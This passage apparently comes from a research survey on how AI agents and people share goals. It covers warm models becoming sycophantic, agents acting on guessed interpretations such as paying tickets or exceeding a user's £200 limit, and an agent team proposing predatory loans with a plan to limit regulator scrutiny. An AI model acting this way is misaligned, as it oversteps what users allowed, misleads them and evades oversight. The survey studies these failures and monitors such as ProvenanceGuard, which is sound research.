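The agent could therefore earn more reward just by sending messages. Without the affective reward, it almost stopped communicating as a game went on. People may have trusted the version that sent more messages because it told them what it was doing. The questions about trust covered whether Bob followed instructions and kept people updated. The question about empathy covered whether he seemed supportive, encouraging or polite, among other things, and an agent can be all of these without recognising how anyone feels.

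The judge's score is better evidence that the agent learned to recognise emotion to some extent. Some simulated partners were anxious, and an agent that reassured them would probably have scored higher. In one example, when an anxious partner expressed doubts, the original model worked alone, while the trained model offered guidance and encouragement. But an agent that encouraged everyone might have scored nearly as well. A fairer test would reward two agents equally for sending messages, but have the judge score one against its partner's real personality and the other against a randomly chosen personality.

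The games with simulated partners also suggest that friendliness has a price. These are averages over the two roles the agent could play in the household game, with the last three rows scored by a language model:

| | Original model | Efficiency reward only | Efficiency and affective rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to finish | 87.3 | 56.5 | 67.6 |
| Helpfulness | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
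| Empathy | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

The version with the affective reward needed about 20% more steps than the efficiency-only version, perhaps partly because each message uses a step. The study with people found no serious loss of efficiency, but with only 15 players it could easily have missed one.

Another comparison in *CollabBench* comes closer to varying what the agent knows about its partner. GPT-5.2 was given the partner's personality profile and the principles by which the judge would score it. In the household game, the average number of steps fell from 65.2 to 60.6. In a cooking game, the average empathy score rose from 2.4 to 3.5, but the game score rose only from 136 to 139. In that game, the extra information changed how empathetic the agent seemed much more than it changed what the pair achieved. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the partner, because the agent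 also had the judge's scoring principles. It also doesn't test whether the agent can recognise emotion as it arises, since an agent can learn from a personality profile that its partner tends to worry but not that something has just gone wrong.

One questionnaire item asked about the fourth outcome: "Did Bob's actions align with your shared goals?" But the same item also asked whether Bob seemed to understand the plan and whether his actions made sense, and the researchers counted the answer towards helpfulness. Both partners also had the same goal in the game, so the answers could not show whether recognition helps partners who start with different goals.

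Sub-plans could still clash. In the cooking game, one agent had to pass onions and dishes across a shared counter to its partner, who was making soup. The agent filled the counter with onions, so there was no room for the dishes and the partner couldn't continue. The partner was an anxious character who kept sending messages. Reassuring her would not have cleared the counter, but a more attentive agent might have taken her messages as a reason to check it.

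### Help for stressed and frustrated people

Some systems use a person's stress to decide when to help. In *AdaptAI* (2025), people did arithmetic, typing, design and data entry once without help and once with an assistant that sensed their stress and offered advice on the task. Afterwards they rated their workload, stress, focus and performance, among other things. This design tests the whole assistant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sensing stress. Good advice might help people whether or not they are stressed, and people may also do better because they have done the same tasks before. An assistant that gave the same advice at random times would be a better comparison.

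Detecting frustration also doesn't settle how a system should respond. *The Frustrometer* (2026) detects it from biomarkers and from how people interact with data visualisations, but leaves adaptive help to future work, arguing that researchers first need to learn when and why people want it. That seems right, since someone frustrated by a puzzle may still want to solve it alone. The detector also needed a baseline session with each user, which would be impractical in ordinary work, though the paper suggests that a system could gradually learn a person's habits instead.

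### Social abilities in isolation

Adding a social ability to a robot can make it harder to work with. In *Addressing joint action challenges in HRI*, a 2022 review of human–robot interaction, Belhassein, Fernández-Castro and colleagues warn that this is especially likely when designers add one ability by itself. They cite an experiment by Thepsoonthorn and colleagues in which a nodding robot seemed uncanny unless it also gestured with its hand.

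The review offers two explanations for such effects. People may feel uneasy when a robot behaves as if it has a mind. They may also expect too much of a robot that looks human or has a pleasant personality. At first they rely on it too heavily and monitor it less, and once they discover what it can really do, they may not want to work with it again.

The worry about expectations applies quite directly to recognising emotion, although recognition differs from nodding and the review does not show that recognition itself does harm. A person cannot see that an agent has recognised an emotion until the agent acts on it. If the agent says, "I can see that the table annoyed you," the person may reasonably assume it knows why, and she then has less reason to explain that the board won't read so much detail. If the agent has only detected anger, its remark has made their misunderstanding harder to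 discover.

Belhassein and colleagues recommend that designers focus on communication, including signals that give both partners the same information. They cite an experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which people collaborated more fluently with a robot whose movements were designed to reveal its intentions than with one that moved as they expected or moved only to complete the task. A text agent could do something similar by heading its outline "Draft for the auditors". The person would see the mistake at once, without the agent having to detect anything about her.

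### Warmth and errors

An agent that responds warmly to a person's feelings may also become less willing to correct her. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher give evidence for this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) and in the version they published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

They took 1,617 real conversations with language models, rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the results. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were higher by the following amounts:

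| What the person's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. When Ibrahim and colleagues prompted models to be warm instead of training them to be warm, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

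This could affect the report. Suppose the person writes, "I'm so down about this. Sales were £4 million, weren't they?" The tables show £3 million, and a partner should tell her. If a warm agent agrees with her to spare her feelings, they will give the board a false figure, and their agreement will look better than it is. They could also fail to correct a mistaken sub-plan in the same way. However, these models were not trained to recognise emotion, and an agent could recognise that she was sad and still give her the right figure.

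Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the training itself, rather than the warmth, had caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with cold, concise replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion. Shi and colleagues trained three models, including one of the Llama models from the earlier experiments, on a larger set of 15,870 conversations. They also trained versions on the original replies, with no change of tone. These neutral versions often did as badly as the warm ones or worse. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, Llama's score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either kind of training. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines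 to the mismatch between casual conversations and the tests.

They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version always answered warmly. The other used a tone suited to the subject, for example direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Most of the losses became smaller, but the warm versions still did worse than the originals on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure:

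| Honesty score on MASK | Original | Always warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Shi and colleagues have shown that warmth is not the only cause of such errors, and perhaps not the main one. Their paper's title overstates this finding, because warm replies led to less honesty than varied ones in all three models. The results are not entirely consistent, since the warm versions had scored higher on MASK than the neutral ones after the earlier training on conversations. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences may be noise.

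Neither team's results justify an agent ignoring feelings. With GPT-4o-mini, a prompt to be warm about everything lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 0.732 to 0.620. A prompt to be warm about feelings and direct about facts scored highest of any prompt. The agent could say it is sorry the person is having a bad week and also tell her that sales were £3 million.

### A direct test

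To test whether emotion recognition helps partners share a goal, researchers would have to vary it, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the partners agree on the goal. A short search found no such experiment, but one may exist.

The board report would make a suitable task. The researchers would privately tell each participant that the report is for the board, and have her ask an agent to help get it ready. In half the sessions, the agent would start with the auditors in mind. In the others it would start with the board, to see whether recognition also led it to abandon a correct plan. The participants would work with one of four agents, which use the same language model and the same tone:

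| Agent | What it knows about her emotion | When it asks who will read the report |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition | Nothing | When her words or edits make it unsure |
| Real recognition | What a recogniser detects in her | When her words, edits or emotion make it unsure |
| False recognition | What the recogniser detected in somebody else | When her words, edits or the other person's emotion make it unsure |
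| Asking | Nothing | At the start |

The comparison includes an agent with false recognition because a recogniser may make an agent ask more questions, and extra questions may help regardless of what prompts them. If real recognition worked no better than false recognition, the agent would have learned nothing useful from the person's emotion. None of the agents should apologise or offer sympathy, since that might affect how much the person likes them and tells them.

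At the end, the researchers would separately ask the person and the agent who the report is for, how long it should be, and what would make them stop work. They would also ask each to predict the other's answers, because partners can want the same thing without knowing it. They could measure whether the partners' sub-plans mesh by counting the paragraphs that one partner wrote and the other had to discard. They would measure time, trust and liking separately. Interviewing people halfway through would be risky, because a question about the readers might prompt the person to mention them to the agent.

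Such an experiment would need far more people than the two user studies had. Suppose 50% of pairs would reach the same goal without recognition and 70% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two of the agents at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 93 pairs for each agent, or about 370 people for all four. They could use a recogniser that works from written messages, so the results would also apply to offices in the European Union, where the ban on inferring employees' emotions covers faces and voices but not text.

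The agent that asks at the start would be hard to outperform in this experiment, because the researchers would have told it which question to ask. In ordinary work, the misunderstanding might be about the period the figures cover or what the board has to decide, and an agent that asked about everything at the start would exhaust the person working with it. Recognising emotion might be more useful there, by helping the agent notice when something is wrong and which part of the draft to ask about. To test this, the researchers could vary the misunderstanding between sessions, tell none of the agents what it is, and allow every agent the same number of questions.

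## How do different readings of one goal make joint work fail?

A reading of a goal is what a partner takes the stated goal to require. For example, a person and her agent may both be working on a report due Friday, but she wants a version for the board and the agent thinks she wants one for the auditors. A draft for the wrong readers wastes a few days, but an agent that can send money or delete files may act on its reading and do something nobody can undo. Adding more agents creates more chances of a misreading, though many failures in such teams have other causes.

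### Settling a request without asking

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, study agents that mean no harm but misunderstand what a user wants. An agent acts through tools, such as a function that sends an email or transfers money, and it can go wrong at three levels:

- *Tool*: the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent pays Daniel instead.
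- *Parameter*: the agent chooses the right tool but enters $300.
- *Interpretation*: the user tells the agent to "handle" some overdue tickets, and the agent pays them.

An agent asked to handle a ticket might pay it when the user wanted to contest it or just to know about it. Interpretation-level misalignment occurs when a request has several plausible interpretations and the agent acts on one without asking. By this definition, an agent that guesses right is still misaligned, because nothing in the request or the context justified its choice.

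A request can be unclear even when its wording is not at fault. "Handle it" would be clear enough if the agent had paid every previous ticket with the user's approval. She and her colleagues therefore call such requests underspecified rather than ambiguous, meaning that the words and context together do not determine what to do.

They make this precise with a test, which an action passes if the tool suits the current step, the agent can trace the values it enters to the request or to earlier results, and no other action would pass the first two checks for the same step. The last condition seems too strict if taken literally. An agent tidying a draft could start with the tables or the footnotes, and the person won't care which. Asking the person is useful only when the answer would change what the agent ought to do.

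To obtain examples, She and colleagues had GPT-5 attempt 188 test cases from a benchmark called Agent-SafetyBench, all of which leave out information the agent needs. Two of the researchers labelled the results and discarded six cases. In 148 of the remaining 182 runs, or 81%, GPT-5 took a misaligned action, usually by its second step. Because the researchers chose only cases with missing information, this figure doesn't show how often agents misread ordinary requests, but it does suggest that GPT-5 usually went ahead when something was missing. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) describe a similar finding in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. On another benchmark, NoisyToolBench, models tended to invent plausible values for missing details when they should have asked.

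### What a clarifying question can prevent

A clarifying question helps only if somebody has the missing fact and the agent notices that it needs that fact. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives fairly clean evidence about the value of the fact itself. In one experiment, three teams changed, undid and restored a shared setting, and a language model had to work out which version was current. When the last event was hidden from the log, three different histories fitted the log equally well. The model was right in 12 to 17 of 40 tasks, about as often as guessing would be, and it did not do significantly better when it reasoned for longer, took votes or divided the work among roles. When Heng added one sentence stating the missing event, the model got all 40 right.

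Noticing the gap is harder. She and colleagues built a system called ProvenanceGuard, which examines each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that fail their test, so that the agent can ask the user first. When it looks for other interpretations, it hides the agent's chosen action from the language model doing the checking, because a model that sees the choice may simply find reasons for it. They compared the system with the usual method of asking a model directly whether an action is misaligned:

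| | Direct judgement | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, underspecified requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, broader set of tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped needlessly | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, broader set of tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Cost per case | $0.003 | $0.011 |

The percentages are averages over 11 language models, and the costs are averages over four. ProvenanceGuard also takes between about 3 seconds per case with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own computer. The increase in needless stops was not statistically significant, but with only 34 aligned runs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

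When misreadings are rare, a larger share of ProvenanceGuard's interruptions is unnecessary. Suppose an agent misreads 10 of every 100 tasks. At the rates in the table, ProvenanceGuard would catch nearly all of those 10 but also stop about 13 of the other 90, so more than half of its interruptions would be unnecessary. The 13 extra questions are worth asking if each takes the person a minute and a wrong version wastes two days, but they are a nuisance if the worst outcome is a misplaced chart.

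She and her colleagues measured whether their system stopped the right actions, but did not ask users the resulting questions. So we don't know how often users' answers would have corrected the agent, or how soon users would start approving everything without reading it.

ProvenanceGuard would also do little for the board report. It checks only actions that change something outside the agent, and it skips free text, because nobody expects every sentence of a draft to come from the request. It takes the agent's plan as given, so if the plan is to write the full version for the auditors, each edit fits and the agent could draft all week without being flagged. The system might stop it on Friday from sending the file to the wrong people. A question at that point would prevent the embarrassment, but the work would already have been wasted.

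### Five agents with one instruction

Suppose the person gives her instruction to five agents, and each reads it correctly with probability 0.9. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five read it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so in about 41% of cases at least one agent is working towards something else. With ten agents, the probability that all are right falls to about 0.35. For five agents to have a 90% chance of all being right, each must be right about 98% of the time.

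Copies of one model may not make independent mistakes. In the extreme case they all read the instruction in the same way, so all five are right 90% of the time and all five are wrong 10% of the time. Oddly, this makes the team more likely to be entirely right. But it also makes a mistake much harder to notice:

| | Independent readings | Identical readings |
|---|---|---|
| All five right | 59% | 90% |
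| All five wrong | 0.001% | 10% |
| Majority right | 99.1% | 90% |

Mistakes by independent agents almost always show up as disagreements, and a vote usually corrects them. (The last row assumes only two possible readings.) Five identical agents never disagree, so a vote among them is no more reliable than one agent's opinion.

Real models are probably somewhere in between. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen evenly and independently among, say, three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted between models from different companies.

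These were benchmark questions, but correlated mistakes seem at least as likely when a colleague's instruction leaves something out, because each copy fills the gap from the same habits. If one copy assumes that reports are for auditors, the other four probably will too, and the person who gave the instruction learns almost nothing from their agreement about whether they understood her. Gradient Institute recommends a mixture of models, rule-based checks and human review, and suggests treating unanimity in an unclear situation as a possible warning. It gives no measurements of how much any of this helps. The person who set the goal is the obvious independent reviewer to check whether the copies misread it.

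### How much of MAST is misread goals?

Inter-agent misalignment occurs when agents in one system fail to track or respond correctly to one another's goals, roles or knowledge. The best-known attempt to count such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues. Six experts examined 150 traces, which are records of what a team of agents wrote and did, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then used the taxonomy to label 1,642 traces from seven systems.

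MAST attributes 32.3% of failures to inter-agent misalignment, a category that covers very different problems. The first three rows below add up to that 32.3%, though MAST does not divide the category this way. The last row is a separate MAST category, which covers checking results.

| What went wrong | Types of failure, with their share of all failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly a misread goal | Drifting off the task 7.4%, not asking for clarification 6.8% | 14.2% |
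| Lost or ignored information | Restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent 1.9%, withholding information 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Action at odds with the agent's own reasoning | Reasoning-action mismatch 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Poor checking | Checking wrongly 9.1%, checking too little 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

Misread goals account for less than half of inter-agent misalignment, and perhaps much less, since an agent can drift off a task it understood. MAST classifies disobeying the task specification, another 11.8% of failures, under system design, but some of those failures may also begin with a misreading. Even if all of them did, misread goals would account for 26% of failures.

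The percentages are also getting old. The traces came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer models may fail in different proportions. Cemri's team showed that a system's design matters as well as its model. Two redesigns of ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, raised its success rate by 9.4% and 15.6%. Those figures measure finished tasks, so we can't tell from them how many misreadings the redesigns prevented.

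Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, asked how many inter-agent failures happen because one agent does not take account of what another knows, believes or intends. In one case, a "coder" agent entered a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole hour, and the "tester" agent should have checked the format before testing the schedule. They coded 242 traces labelled in MAST as inter-agent misalignment and could turn only 39 (16%) into a clear question about a partner's state of mind with a better action as the answer. Another 146 did not fit their criteria, 36 had no partner with a relevant state of mind, and 21 were too ambiguous to use.

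That share is low, but agents may also have misunderstood each other in some of the other 84%, because a trace can involve a misunderstanding without containing enough evidence to build a test question. The sample is also lopsided, since 217 of the 242 traces came from one system, MetaGPT.

Ishfaq and Melo hoped to use the 39 questions to train agents to keep better track of their partners. They tried this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the training changed it so little that it gave identical answers before and after, with 2 of 28 test questions correct. They say the experiment can't establish whether such training works.

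### Wrong framings and dropped limits

Two taxonomies from October 2026 look at situations that MAST treats only briefly. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They built their taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, and then compared failed debates with 500 that ended correctly:

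| Share of debates containing the error | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding of the task | 35% | 35% |

Of the successful debates, 91% contained at least one error. Agents started out with mistakes in both successful and failed debates, and the main difference was whether anybody corrected them. This suggests that agents can recover from a wrong start. But the comparison probably overstates the difference a little. The language model that labelled the errors was not given the outcome of each debate, but it could see the answers, and a framing looks more persistent when the final answer is obviously wrong.

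The 60% can't be compared with MAST's 14.2% either, because the shares in MAST add up to 100%, whereas Pitre and colleagues gave most debates several labels. Their framings also concern the problem in a question rather than what a person wanted.

They also found that letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Teams built from a single model communicated more smoothly than mixed teams but recovered from mistakes less often, as we would expect if copies of a model miss the same mistakes. Looking up documents would help with the board report only if somebody had written down who the readers were.

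When one agent delegates a task to another, the goal may change on the way, whereas agents in a debate all receive the same question. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with private documents and instructions. One of their 20 types of failure is "scope distortion", in which a limit set by the original person, such as a price ceiling or a requirement to get approval, is dropped, narrowed or broadened during delegation. Suppose a person tells her agent to buy some market data for under £200 and to check with her first. Her agent tells a second agent only to "buy the market data", and the second agent buys it for £900. The second agent has followed its instruction correctly, but that instruction left out her price limit and her request to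 be consulted.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that agents often contacted a colleague only if the task description named that colleague as having something they needed. Otherwise, an agent might file a document that described a report as "not provided" when another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. So if one agent says the report is for the auditors, the rest will probably believe it. These were recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the habit has persisted through several generations of models. Shekkizhar's team think the rules for exchanging messages should force agents to check such claims, since they don't do so on their own.

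### Correct parts that do not fit together

Agents can also fail as a team when each of them acts reasonably on what it can see. Heng states an exact condition for one version of this problem. Let *x* be a possible state of the world, C(*x*) the set of actions that would be valid in it, and *y* everything the agents can observe. They can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every *y*,

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all the worlds *x* that would look like *y*.

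All the worlds that fit what the agents see must have at least one valid action in common. Agents who can't tell two worlds apart will do the same thing in both, so the action has to be valid in both.

In the report example, the readers are the board in one world and the auditors in the other. Checking the tables is valid in both worlds, but no version of the report is valid in both, and the agent has to send one on Friday. Heng's condition is a better guide to when an agent should ask than the test from She and colleagues, because Heng's excludes choices that make no difference. The agent can delay asking while it has work that is useful in both worlds, but it must ask before that work runs out.

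Agents therefore can't solve the problem by talking among themselves if none of them knows who the readers are, even if they add planners, reviewers or votes. If there are *k* possible worlds and no action is valid in more than one, the best success rate they can guarantee, whichever world they are in, is 1/*k*. That is one half when the report could be for the board or the auditors. An agent that gives the board version a probability of 0.75 can pick it and be right 75% of the time on average, but it will be wrong every time the readers are the auditors.

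A different failure can occur even when nothing is hidden. Suppose the report may run to ten pages and three agents write four pages each. Any two sections fit within the limit, so checking each pair reveals no problem, but the whole report is twelve pages long. Different readings of the goal can have the same effect. If one agent writes a summary for the board and another writes the main text for the auditors, each part may be good, but together they don't make a report that anyone would want.

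Heng's remedy is to let the software around the agents keep the shared facts and enforce the shared rules, instead of relying on each agent to respect them. It produced some striking results:

| Failure | Without the repair | Repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team exceeds a shared limit of 20 commands | 5 of 5 runs | Show agents the running count | 4 of 5 runs |
| Team exceeds a shared limit of 20 commands | 5 of 5 runs | Refuse the 21st command | 0 of 5 runs |
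| Hidden clash of identities in merged data | 9 of 40 merges | Check the whole network, not just pairs | 0 of 40 merges |
| Agent misses that its finished change was undone | Score of 0.07 | Notify the agent | Score of 1.00 |

Some of these results were nearly inevitable, since a team can't use 21 commands if the software blocks the 21st. Five runs per condition are also too few to tell whether showing agents the count helped slightly or not at all. The work is a preprint by one author at a company, and other researchers have not yet repeated it.

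More importantly, software can enforce only a rule that somebody has stated. It can hold a team to 20 commands or ten pages, but not to "short enough for the board" until one of them learns that the board is involved. The software also needs an owner with authority over every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

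### How a simulated company lost the cause of an outage

Krishnan's experiment in *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (Strange Loop Canon) shows how a team can gradually change a story without any agent inventing a falsehood. Five agents ran a simulated service company as heads of operations, finance, customer success, engineering and risk. One of the company's main customers had an outage, and the agents had to respond as evidence came in over several rounds. The company's contract, a service-level agreement, entitled the customer to a credit and a review after an outage of a certain length.

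Part of the cause was a decision to hold an approval. The finance agent wrote that the problem was "release timing" and did not mention the decision. The engineering agent worked from that description and wrote about a sequence of releases. The operations agent read engineering's version and moved the job to "monitoring". By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause. By then its billing system also showed the contract's clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger the credit.

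Each role described the incident in terms of its own job and passed that description to the next. This part of the failure was mostly lost information. But the agents also saw decisive evidence in the fifth round, then wrote five more accounts that ignored it. Krishnan suspects that they stuck to their job descriptions and that correcting the record was nobody's job. If so, they had read "deal with the outage" as "do my part of the paperwork", a narrower goal than the company's.

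A single agent that handled the same incident did not drift, so dividing the work seems to have contributed to the drift. This result needs caution because Krishnan does not report the number of runs and had first tried several other scenarios in which the agents behaved well. In one of these, every agent could see the same memo, and they acted like people editing one note and did not drift. A shared record therefore looks like a promising fix, but the experiment was designed to produce a failure, not to measure how well a fix works. Shared records also went out of date in Lindley and colleagues' work on long tasks, so somebody would need to maintain the memo.

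### When agents agree and people would object

Agents that read a goal the same way can still pursue it in a way that people would reject. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. In ten tasks, based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, a team of programmers built a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting misinformation and a system for treating sepsis that could save money by missing cases.

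In one consultancy task, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and instead suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically, and included a plan to limit scrutiny from regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

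A language model graded the consultancy proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that attempted the task. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also scored single agents higher, though their scores correlated only moderately with the grading model's (0.57).

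The emails suggest this happened partly because specialists concentrated on their own part, such as financial projections, and lost sight of the whole. When some agents raised ethical concerns or refused to take part, others stopped writing to them, so the agent that put the proposal together heard mostly from those who had cooperated. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the system as a whole.

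It is unclear whose wishes the teams departed from. The bank asked for higher profits, and the team's plan served that request better than the single agent's did. The study measures departures from a developer's published standard, and the people with most reason to object are the borrowers, who took no part in the conversation. So the team may have read the client's goal correctly but left out the limits that the client, the law or the public would put on it. This is a little like scope distortion, except that nobody had written these limits into the task.

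The result also depends on the model. Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but the gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. OpenAI's models also showed a smaller gap, but their single agents had lower ethics scores to begin with. Changing who could email whom made little difference. Simple forms of review didn't close the gap either, perhaps because a reviewer inside the team works from the same brief as everyone else.
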